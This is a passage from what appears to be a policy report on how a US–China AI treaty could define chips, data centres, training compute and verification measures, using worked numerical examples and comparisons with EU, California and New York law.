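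The difficulty of distinguishing training-capable chips from inference-only chips blocks inspections only if the agreement depends on that distinction. Under a hardwired pause, this difficulty would meet all three conditions, and the parties couldn't resolve it through drafting alone because they would need a test that engineers have not yet devised. A cap on total computing power could count both kinds of chip, so it could begin without the distinction.

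## What counts as an AI data centre, and which sites could inspectors enter?

After agreeing which chips to count, the parties must agree where inspectors may go to count them. Governments could define a data centre by its building, campus, network, power draw, chips or operator, and each definition produces a different list of sites. A low size threshold for declaring sites would make much of this disagreement manageable, because an owner who divided a large site would still have to declare most of the pieces. Chips that a company rents abroad and computers that belong to armed forces are harder to deal with.

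### Six ways to define a site

The proposed Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a US bill released in September 2026, uses three definitions of a data centre, so a project could meet one but not another. The bill deals partly with who pays for the electricity that data centres use. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that one section covers buildings of any size at a single location that mainly contain computing equipment and connect to the grid. Another covers data centres that draw at least 20 megawatts, and adds together sites under common ownership or control. A reporting section covers an end-user, or a group of end-users in one place, whose main purpose is to house computing equipment.

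The same is true of the invented site X. Its first hall, with 20,000 GPUs, draws about 36 megawatts. Its second hall, 12 kilometres away, would draw about 27 megawatts with 15,000 GPUs.

| Basis of the definition | Treatment of site X | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Two sites | An owner can spread chips over many small buildings |
| Campus, within 10 km | Two sites | An owner can build just beyond the limit |
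| Network | One site if the chips can work on one task | An owner can disconnect the halls |
| Power draw, 20 MW or more | Both halls covered | Misses stored chips; includes bitcoin mines |
| Chip count | Both halls covered if the limit is low enough | Outsiders cannot check the count |
| Operator | One site if one company runs both | Misses a hall with many small tenants |

Power draw is the easiest measure to check from outside, but 20 megawatts is enough to supply about 11,000 GPUs, at 130 kilowatts per rack including cooling. A limit on chips fits the purpose of an AI treaty better, but inspectors might have to go inside a building to find out whether the treaty allows them to enter. Negotiators could use power draw to determine which buildings inspectors may check, and chips to determine which ones a state must declare.

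Existing proposals differ widely in how many sites they would cover. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would cover many university and company server rooms, and they would have governments consolidate the chips in monitored facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI treaty organisation that would routinely visit only "top-tier facilities", though they don't give a size.

The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two at each. An AI inspectorate that carried out as many could visit each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks almost three times a month. But those sites have less than half of the world's AI computing power, and the inspectorate would have no routine way to see the rest.

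### A trial definition

No government has proposed the following definition, but it is useful for finding out where the wording fails:

> A declared AI data centre is any group of rooms whose AI chips have a combined TPP of more than 12 million, whether or not the chips are in use. Rooms belong to one group if they share an owner or operator and are within 10 kilometres of each other, or if their chips form one cluster. The state where the rooms are located declares them. If that state is not a party, each party declares the chips that its companies own or rent there, if those chips exceed the same limit.

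The limit of 12 million comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. The limit equals the combined score of about 758 H100s.

#### A campus of linked buildings

If a fast link joins site X's two halls, the host state declares one site of 35,000 GPUs. If the owner cuts the link, each hall still exceeds the limit, so the state declares two sites and inspectors can enter both. To keep the first hall's 20,000 GPUs off the list, the owner would have to split them among at least 27 places, all more than 10 kilometres apart and with no fast links between them. This assumes that each GPU is only as fast as an H100; faster ones would need more places. If the limit were 30,000 GPUs, cutting the link between the halls would take both off the list.

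Owners rearrange their sites around definitions. The American rule also counts "linked data centers" together. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Law firms also differ on what makes sites linked. According to Morrison Foerster, linked sites share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same list with "or". Taken literally, Katten's version could link two halls that only kept backup copies of each other's files. The firms may just be paraphrasing, but a treaty in English and Chinese would need the right conjunction in both languages.

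#### A hall that mixes AI chips with others

Suppose a hall has 600 racks of ordinary servers and 60 racks of AI chips. The AI racks hold 4,320 GPUs, which is well above the limit, so the host state must declare them. The answer would be less certain if the definition depended on what the hall was "primarily" for. AI racks make up only 9 per cent of the total, but they use as much electricity as all the ordinary racks combined, because each AI rack draws 100 kilowatts and each ordinary rack draws 10.

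The American rule also exempts computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. A company relying on this exception must file a report. Copying the exception into a treaty would be risky, because an inspector can't tell from looking at a chip whether it is being used to run a recommender system or train a new model.

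### Rented chips in a third country

A data centre in Malaysia might have a Malaysian landlord, chips owned by a Singaporean company, and a Chinese tenant who uses them over the internet. The Biden administration addressed such arrangements in a January 2025 rule that Washington never enforced. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule recognised that different companies might own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, protect the software and use the computing power.

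Chinese companies have rented a lot of computing power abroad. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms. Three gigawatts is more than 80 times the power draw of site X's first hall.

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that American export controls did not cover selling computing power over the internet, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023, the Bureau restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't expressly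 specify whether such an entity could be a tenant.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now maintains that "for an entity" has always included a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and advises companies in violation to report themselves. Because the phrase was undefined, companies can now be accused of violations over deals that are up to three years old.

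The November rule adds another test. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or certain other places. The two tests can give opposite answers:

- A Chinese company rents 700 of a site's 1,000 H100s. It uses 70 per cent of the site, but only 11.1 million TPP, so it meets the older test and not the newer one.
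- A Chinese company rents 10,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s. It uses 158 million TPP, but only 10 per cent of the site, so it meets the newer test and not the older one.

Holland & Knight report that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later takes on a Chinese tenant above the limit needs the bureau's authorisation, so a site can come under the rule even if no chips are moved.

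The rule's legal basis is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought new legislation was necessary. The article also notes that the rule never defines "remote access", although the phrase is in the rule's title.

Under the trial definition, Malaysia would declare the hall if it had joined the treaty. It may soon have the information to do so, because its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If only the United States and China had joined, China would declare the chips its company rented, and the United States would declare them too if an American company owned them.

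Inspectors could compare the two declarations, but a cap on each country's chips would need a rule for which country's total a chip counts towards. Only Malaysia, not Washington or Beijing, could let inspectors into the building.

The US government would have some evidence of its own. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. According to National Law Review, these exempt shipments require monthly reports of the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP), destination and any additional end-users. The reports would contain close to the same information as a treaty declaration, but only the US government would receive them.

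### Military and intelligence sites

The trial definition has no military exemption, so both governments would have to declare computers used by their armed forces and intelligence agencies, which neither is likely to accept. But if the military were completely exempt, a government could transfer a training cluster to its defence ministry, or put one military project in a commercial hall and close the whole hall to inspectors. The Soviet Union tried something similar with its naval infantry's tanks in 1990.

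The rule that the host state declares a site also fails here. If the United States put a cluster on an American base in Japan, the Japanese government would have to declare chips it had no way to count. The state whose forces control a base would have to declare the site instead.

If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the American export rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten. A treaty could similarly discourage secrecy by counting any site closed to inspectors as if it were full of AI chips. A closed military site that drew 100 megawatts would count as about 55,000 GPUs, and the state could reduce that number by opening some of its rooms.

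This would work for a cap on chips, since secret sites would use up a state's allowance. It would not help much with a limit on training runs, because inspectors would still not know what the chips were doing. It would also miss chips in storage.

| Site | Who declares it? | Who can admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Campus of linked buildings | Host state | Host state |
| Hall with AI and other chips | Host state | Host state |
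| Malaysian hall with a Chinese tenant | Malaysia, if a party; otherwise China, and the US if an American company owns the chips | Malaysia |
| Military or intelligence site | State whose forces or agency control it | The same state, which would probably refuse |

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors' access to a site can range from very limited to extensive. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could similarly check what chips went in and out without learning anything about the models inside.

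Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first, because they think robust checks on how operators use the chips probably require it. They expect that fewer inspections will be needed once engineers have developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms.

The risk to trade secrets and to a model's parameters grows as inspectors get closer to the chips. Managed access could reduce this risk by banning inspectors from bringing storage devices or connecting anything to the network. The host's staff could operate the equipment while the inspectors watched, and show them only the result both sides had agreed to share. An inspector who is counting chips does not need to see a model's parameters or training data.

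In the mixed hall, the host could cover the ordinary servers but let inspectors read how much power each rack used. A covered rack that drew 100 kilowatts would be suspicious. But an owner could spread AI chips across enough racks that each one's power use looked ordinary, so inspectors would also need the right to choose some covered racks and have the host open them.

If the host refused, the parties could count the rack as full, as they would a closed military site. At site X, the forty racks under a sheet would add 2,880 GPUs to the count. The host could keep its secret, but covering the racks would no longer help it hide chips from a cap.

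### Routine, challenge and automatic visits

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites, so these visits would not find a site that a state had left off its list. A state that suspects another of breaking the agreement can request a visit, called a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that, in practice, states don't make such requests when a great power backs the suspected state.

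Under their Uppsala proposal, a "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data that operators volunteered. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. The proposal would also keep routine visits and visits at a state's request.

This could get around a reluctance to accuse powerful states, but the parties would have to define an anomaly. Suppose the network checked 1,000 sites every day and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm. Inspectors would make about 365 unnecessary visits a year. Raising the threshold so that only one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm would reduce that to about 37, but the network would probably miss more real breaches. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers.

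Automatic visits would be less useful in a treaty between only the United States and China, because neither has a patron to protect it and each would probably be willing to accuse the other. The Uppsala group's data also suggest that such a treaty would use the two countries' own inspectors. In the group's database, bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. A yearly quota could prevent either side from using challenge inspections to harass the other, though the test-ban negotiators of 1963 could not agree on a number.

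### Objections from governments and companies

Governments may object that an enemy could use a list of data centres to target missiles or cyberattacks. The objection is weak for the largest sites, which are already visible in satellite images, but stronger for small and military ones. The parties could reduce the risk by keeping declarations confidential, or by giving inspectors the exact location of a small site only shortly before a visit.

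Companies have more reason to worry that an inspector could visit their data centre one year and work for a rival the next. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty could require inspectors to wait several years before working for a rival, but that would make it even harder to recruit them.

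Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that a chemical inspector can test for a banned substance, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. That is a serious objection to inspecting models, but inspectors who only count chips would not have to make this judgement.

Scher and colleagues concede that the inspections they propose might leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they think a race to build superintelligence would be much worse. Only governments that share their view of the danger will accept this reasoning. A government that wants a modest cap on chips would have good reason to start with less intrusive inspections.

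### When a dispute about sites would stop inspections

Disagreement over the boundary of site X would block inspections under a limit of 30,000 GPUs. Under a limit of 12 million TPP, both halls would be on the list whether they counted as one site or two, so inspectors could start work while a commission settled the exact boundaries.

The parties couldn't apply a cap on national totals until they agreed whether to count chips rented abroad. Before that, China couldn't calculate its total, and a state that benefited from the confusion could keep renting while a commission argued. An agreement that covered only sites on the parties' own territory could start without settling that question, but it would give both countries a reason to build elsewhere. American companies could do so more easily than Chinese ones while the November rule remained in force, so Beijing would have grounds to insist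 on first deciding whether rented chips count.

A military exemption also meets all three conditions for a blocking dispute. Counting closed sites as full would solve the problem for a cap on chips if both governments accepted the drawbacks. For a limit on training runs, the parties would need another way to check those sites, or they would have to accept leaving them unchecked.

The parties could write their declarations without agreeing on every detail of access. At a minimum, they would need to give inspectors the right to enter every declared site that was not closed, count its AI chips, and count any covered rack as full if the host refused to open it. A commission could decide later whether inspectors may also read records of network traffic.

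## What counts as training a model?

Inspectors could count every chip at a site and still not know whether its owner was training a model. If the parties capped each training run at, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to agree on which operations count as part of the run, because that choice could decide whether the run was legal. Engineers don't need a fixed rule for this. To improve a model, they alternate between changing its parameters and running it, and they estimate the computation mainly to compare methods, using whatever convention suits the comparison.

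### Five ways to improve a model

Initial training, or pre-training, starts from random parameters and adjusts them while the model predicts the next token in a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the parameters on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore generates much of its own training data. Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in later training. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger model to copy its abilities cheaply.

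The last column of this table is for a hypothetical observer who can see what kind of operations the chips perform but not what happens to the results.

| Activity | Does it change parameters? | Does it look like inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, after each batch of answers | Yes, while the model writes answers |
| Generating synthetic data | No, but later training on it does | Yes |
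| Distillation | Only the copy's | Yes for the original, no for the copy |

Developers can also merge the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports experiments with a small model of 124 million parameters in which material normally used in a separate middle stage was mixed into both initial training and reinforcement learning. A treaty that listed stages by name would be hard to apply to such a run.

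### Estimating the operations

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about four. Adding these, as *BREAD* (2025) does, gives the standard estimates:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

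Training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 per cent below a limit of 10²⁶.

But an earlier version of the same model wrote 10¹² of those training tokens. The developer had it generate 2 × 10¹³ tokens and threw away 95 per cent. Generating all of them took 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If generation counts as training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer has broken the limit.

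If each of site X's 20,000 GPUs ran at half the rated speed of an H100, the training would take about 105 days and the generation about 23. During those 23 days, the hall would do the same kind of work as one that serves a chatbot.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count because researchers use different methods. *BREAD* uses six operations per parameter for each practice token, apparently treating the generation of an answer and the forward pass of the update as one step. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts them separately, for a total of eight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two more if the developer runs the answers through a reference model, a fixed copy used to keep the new model from drifting too far. For 2 × 10¹³ practice tokens and the model above, these methods give 6, 8 and 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the last estimate,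 reinforcement learning alone would use up the whole limit, leaving none for initial training.

None of these figures includes the computation that a separate model uses to score the answers, and that amount can be large. In the method that *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes, estimating the rewards takes up almost all the computation in the training loop.

"Parameters" also needs a definition, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts only these active parameters. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who put the total number of parameters into the formula would overstate the training compute tenfold.

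The European Commission (2025) also lets developers estimate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An inspector could make a similar estimate without knowing anything about the model, but might count operations that a declaration leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If they repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Commission excludes this recalculation, so the chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a run that the developer correctly declared as 9 × 10²⁵.

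### What existing laws include

The EU, California and New York have written thresholds on training computation into law, mainly to decide which developers must report on their models and manage the risks. None of these laws prohibits a training run for being too large.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same words (New York State Senate).

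The EU has the most detailed rules about what to count. They are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the Commission published two weeks before the obligations began to apply.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Included | Included |
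| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Included | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the original model in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a model that scores answers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned |

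Under the EU's counting rules, the hypothetical run would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer might be able to bring the total back to 9 × 10²⁵ by posting its synthetic data online. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public material. The exclusion is sensible when somebody else generated the data, and a treaty that copied it would need to limit it to those cases.

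The American laws leave a different gap. A developer who generated the 2 × 10¹³ tokens during reinforcement learning would probably have to count that computation as training. A developer who generated the tokens first and later fine-tuned the model on the best of them could argue that only the fine-tuning counts, even though the chips did much the same computation in both cases.

Even within the EU guidelines, "training compute" has two meanings. For deciding whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it means the cumulative computation, including what is used to generate synthetic data. For models below that level, it means only the computation that directly contributes to changing parameters. A regulator who knows which meaning applies can work with this, but two governments could each cite the guidelines to support a different total.

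#### Copies and modifications

According to National Law Review, New York's original law covered distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that removed the distillation clause and a test of whether the computation had cost more than $100 million.

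Without such a clause, a copy can fall far below the threshold. Suppose the invented model generates 10¹² tokens and the developer trains a copy with a tenth as many parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training the copy takes 3 × 10²³, which together are 1.3 per cent of the threshold. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but perhaps by much less than those figures suggest.

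When one company fine-tunes another's model, it is unclear who should declare the result. Suppose an American company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Chinese company uses another 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune it. California law counts both, so the result is a frontier model, at 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the law defines a frontier developer as somebody who has used enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on one reading neither company has.

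The EU would treat the Chinese company as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original computation, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, also 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A treaty could use a similar fraction to decide which state declares the modified model, but it would also have to stop a company from making ten modifications in a row, each just below the threshold.

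#### Room for error

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10²⁶. That margin is larger than the disputed generation in the invented example. It does little harm in a law that asks a company to notify a regulator, but a treaty prohibiting runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would need either a smaller margin or a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

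The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. This avoids the problem with the American reporting threshold for clusters, but a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit values could finish the same run on an H100 in about half the time without changing the declared total.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A limit on FLOP is a substitute for a limit on what models can do, but better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same FLOP limit. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, so the current rate could be quite different.

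Even if the range still held, a limit would lose much of its meaning within two years. A developer who stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP would by then get a model that would have needed 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier at the slow end of the range, 8 × 10²⁶ at the central estimate, or 2.8 × 10²⁷ at the fast end. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that rapid progress could let a given amount of computation support far more capable models. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a run stayed below a set number of operations without anybody knowing whether the limit addressed the danger.

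*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and updating them as the technology changes. Domestic regulators can do this alone. The European Commission must adjust its threshold when necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. One of the criteria the department must consider is whether people other than the developer could verify that the definition applies, and treaty drafters should want this too.

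The Commission first suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models in a working paper, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and settled on 10²³, ten times higher, a few months later. Rival states would find such a change harder, because the one with better algorithms would gain from keeping the limit unchanged. They could instead write automatic changes into the treaty, for instance by halving the limit each year unless both agreed to stop. This would be crude, but neither side could block the change by refusing to meet. It would also catch smaller developers over time, since a limit that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below 10²⁴ in seven years.

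### What "only inference" would mean

Some engineers want to make claims about computing power provable. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a hardware company that is building a pilot system, gives three examples of claims that verification tools might support:

- a set of chips is only doing inference, not training
- the model running on those chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests
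- a training run follows agreed code and data

Lucid Computing, a startup working on the same problem, runs a test cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods. Amodo does not present the list as final and asks companies and governments which claims matter most.

The first claim could be true of a building that performs most of the computation in training. Suppose site X's first hall only runs inference, generating answers and sending the best ones to the second hall, which uses them to change the parameters. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a way to estimate the first hall's share, since a developer who samples several answers for each one accepted has to generate them all. At ten samples per accepted answer, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token the developer keeps, and the update takes six, so the first hall would perform 77 per cent of the computation.

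A claim about the hardware therefore needs a condition on where the outputs go. A claim that the chips do "only" inference also needs a time period, because the same chips could do inference on Monday and training on Tuesday.

For the second claim, the parties would have to decide how much a model can change and still count as the same model. Developers often reduce the precision of a model's weights to make it run faster, or attach an adapter. A strict definition would require new tests after every trivial change, while a loose one would let a developer test one model and run a rather different one.

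The word "data" makes the third claim hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The model generates most of the data during the run, so the parties could not approve it in advance. They could approve the problems and the program that scores the answers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states do not have to wait for such tools. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could enter the buildings and read staff communications and work logs. The logs might show them why a hall had generated 2 × 10¹³ tokens, which no measurement of the chips would reveal. The treaty could then define training partly by its purpose. But the inspectors would still need to know which purposes the treaty covered. Few governments would also give a rival's officials that much access.

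### "Pause", "pace" and "frontier"

Politicians and campaigners use even looser terms for a limit. According to an FAQ quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an international pause enforced by treaty. The "hardwired pause" would apply to the manufacture of training-capable chips, and someone could support either pause without supporting the other.

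A pause in training could also either let developers finish a run already under way or require them to stop it. It might or might not allow fine-tuning to repair a security flaw. If generating tokens did not count as training, the developer in the example could produce its 2 × 10¹³ tokens during the pause and have them ready for the next run.

"Pace" has become a popular alternative. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools that would help humanity deliberately pace "the frontier of automated AI development". That phrase might refer to all advanced models, or only to the use of AI to build better AI.

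To pace AI development, the parties would have to choose how to measure its speed. They might let the computation allowed for the largest training run double each year. At Epoch AI's central estimate, better algorithms would also make each operation about 2.8 times as effective after a year, so developers could train models that would previously have needed about 5.7 times the old limit. A minimum time between releases would be easier to check, but it would not stop developers from training new models and using them privately.

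"Frontier" can refer to a fixed level or a moving one. California and New York use a fixed level of 10²⁶ operations. The EU uses a different term for its own category and compares a model's capabilities with those of "the most advanced models". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies, but the developer can contest this. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be at nine times the EU threshold but still below the one in California and New York.

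A definition that moves with the frontier stays useful longer than a fixed one, but it suits a treaty poorly. A government could not tell whether its own model was at the frontier without knowing how good the other side's best unreleased model was, which is one of the things each side most wants to hide.

### What the parties would have to settle first

Disagreement over whether generation counts as training would block inspections under a cap on training runs. The two sides could not compare their declarations. The invented run would breach the cap under only one of the two readings, and its developer could finish training while a commission argued about it.

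Counting all inference as training would avoid having to decide which inference qualifies, but a widely used chatbot with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations after generating 10¹⁴ tokens. A better rule would count the compute used to generate all samples, including discarded ones, whenever the developer used any of them to train a model. The commission could grant exceptions later.

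States could also declare the compute used for generation, parameter updates and scoring separately. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) asks researchers to report roughly this split for scientific reasons. A commission could then change the counting rule without asking every developer to reconstruct old runs.

Distillation also meets the three conditions, since a developer could keep making copies during any delay. The parties can settle the wording in one sentence that includes or excludes the original model's computation, but excluding it would leave a very large gap in a treaty meant to limit what models can do. The text must also set the starting threshold, but later changes can wait if the treaty lowers the limit automatically.

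The terms "pause", "pace" and "frontier" would block inspections only if they appeared in an article that created a duty. They are harmless in a preamble, and the articles could instead specify a number of computing operations and a date. A cap on chips could take effect without a definition of training.

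## What counts as a verification measure, and how much certainty is enough?

A verification measure is a single procedure, such as counting chips, monitoring a gate by camera or taking satellite images, that yields evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures for AI, but they sort and name them differently, and some count as verification things that others do not. A treaty can avoid most of this confusion by describing each procedure instead of relying on its name. Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder, because inspectors can never prove that nobody is cheating.

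### Four ways to sort the same tools

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose consent they need. A state can use "national technical means" without asking anyone, and the paper includes satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence in this group. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected state's permission, while location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need the manufacturers' help. The list does not include copying network traffic, which now gets much of the engineers' attention.

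Three longer overviews group verification measures differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* groups them by what the parties want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic. Baker and colleagues group them by the source of the evidence. Their six "layers" are security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues use four groups: techniques a state can use alone, mechanisms on the AI chip, mechanisms elsewhere in the hardware, and checks that rely on personnel.

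| Measure or name | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who report a breach | A national technical means | Useful for many goals | A layer of its own | Personnel-centred verification |
| Measuring a site's electricity | A national technical means | One way to classify what chips are doing | Analog sensors | Unilateral from outside, off-chip hardware inside |
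| Satellite images | First on the list | Less reliable than tracking chips | A supplement, not a layer | A unilateral technique |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Chip-based reporting | On-chip mechanisms | On-chip security features | On-chip mechanisms |
| "FlexHEG" | Not listed | A secure processor that works with the AI chip | A kind of network tap | A tamper-resistant enclosure with its own computing |

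These headings could cause trouble if negotiators used them in an agreement. The SALT I parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which meant satellites and other sensors. If the term also covered whistleblowers, the same promise would require China to let its engineers report to Washington and the United States to let its engineers report to Beijing, which neither government would knowingly accept.

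The term "FlexHEG" (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) covers several different devices. If a treaty required a FlexHEG at every site, the owner might have to add a processor to each chip, or might only need to put a few boxes on the network cables.

The number of measures in a treaty is also a poor guide to its strength. A treaty could provide for satellite images, customs records and voluntary reports, for example, and still give nobody a way to look inside a data centre. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, examine how to measure the intensity of verification, since tools differ in features such as the depth of access they give. Their paper came out of a two-day exercise in which arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed treaty data for lessons about AI.

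### Verification, monitoring, evaluation and audit

Wasil and colleagues count something as a verification method only if it could directly detect a breach by a party trying to hide one. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, uses a wider definition. She looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, including voluntary reporting. Her example of existing practice is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's capabilities and risks.

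If a treaty used the wider definition and required each party to "accept verification measures", a government could point to its companies' system cards and claim to have complied. But a company that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of the card. The narrower definition is therefore safer for a treaty between rivals, though the wider one may suit an early agreement that has only voluntary commitments to check.

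Three other words are easy to confuse with verification:

- **Monitoring** obtains information, such as a site's power use. Harack and colleagues call this verification too.
- **Evaluation** tests what a model can do or how it behaves.
- **An audit** is an independent examination of an organisation's records or practices against a standard.

A developer might test whether its model helps people build biological weapons, and an auditor might confirm that the developer ran the test properly. A foreign government would still want to verify that the model in the data centre is the one that passed. The auditor and the government can use the same technology, but they can't rely on it equally. An auditor may be satisfied with a report signed by an Nvidia chip, whereas the Chinese government would have to ask whether the US government could get Nvidia to fake it.

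The Chinese text of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses *hecha* (核查) for verification, while engineers usually use *yanzheng* (验证) for checking a product against its specification. There appears to be no published evidence of which word Chinese officials would choose for AI. Since much of the work on verifying AI comes from engineers, a translator could easily choose *yanzheng*. A clause on the *yanzheng* of a training run might then require the run's owner to check that it worked, without giving foreign inspectors the right to look at it. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying *hecha* in the Chinese text and matching it to a numbered English definition, as START I did with its Russian terms.

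### How four measures work

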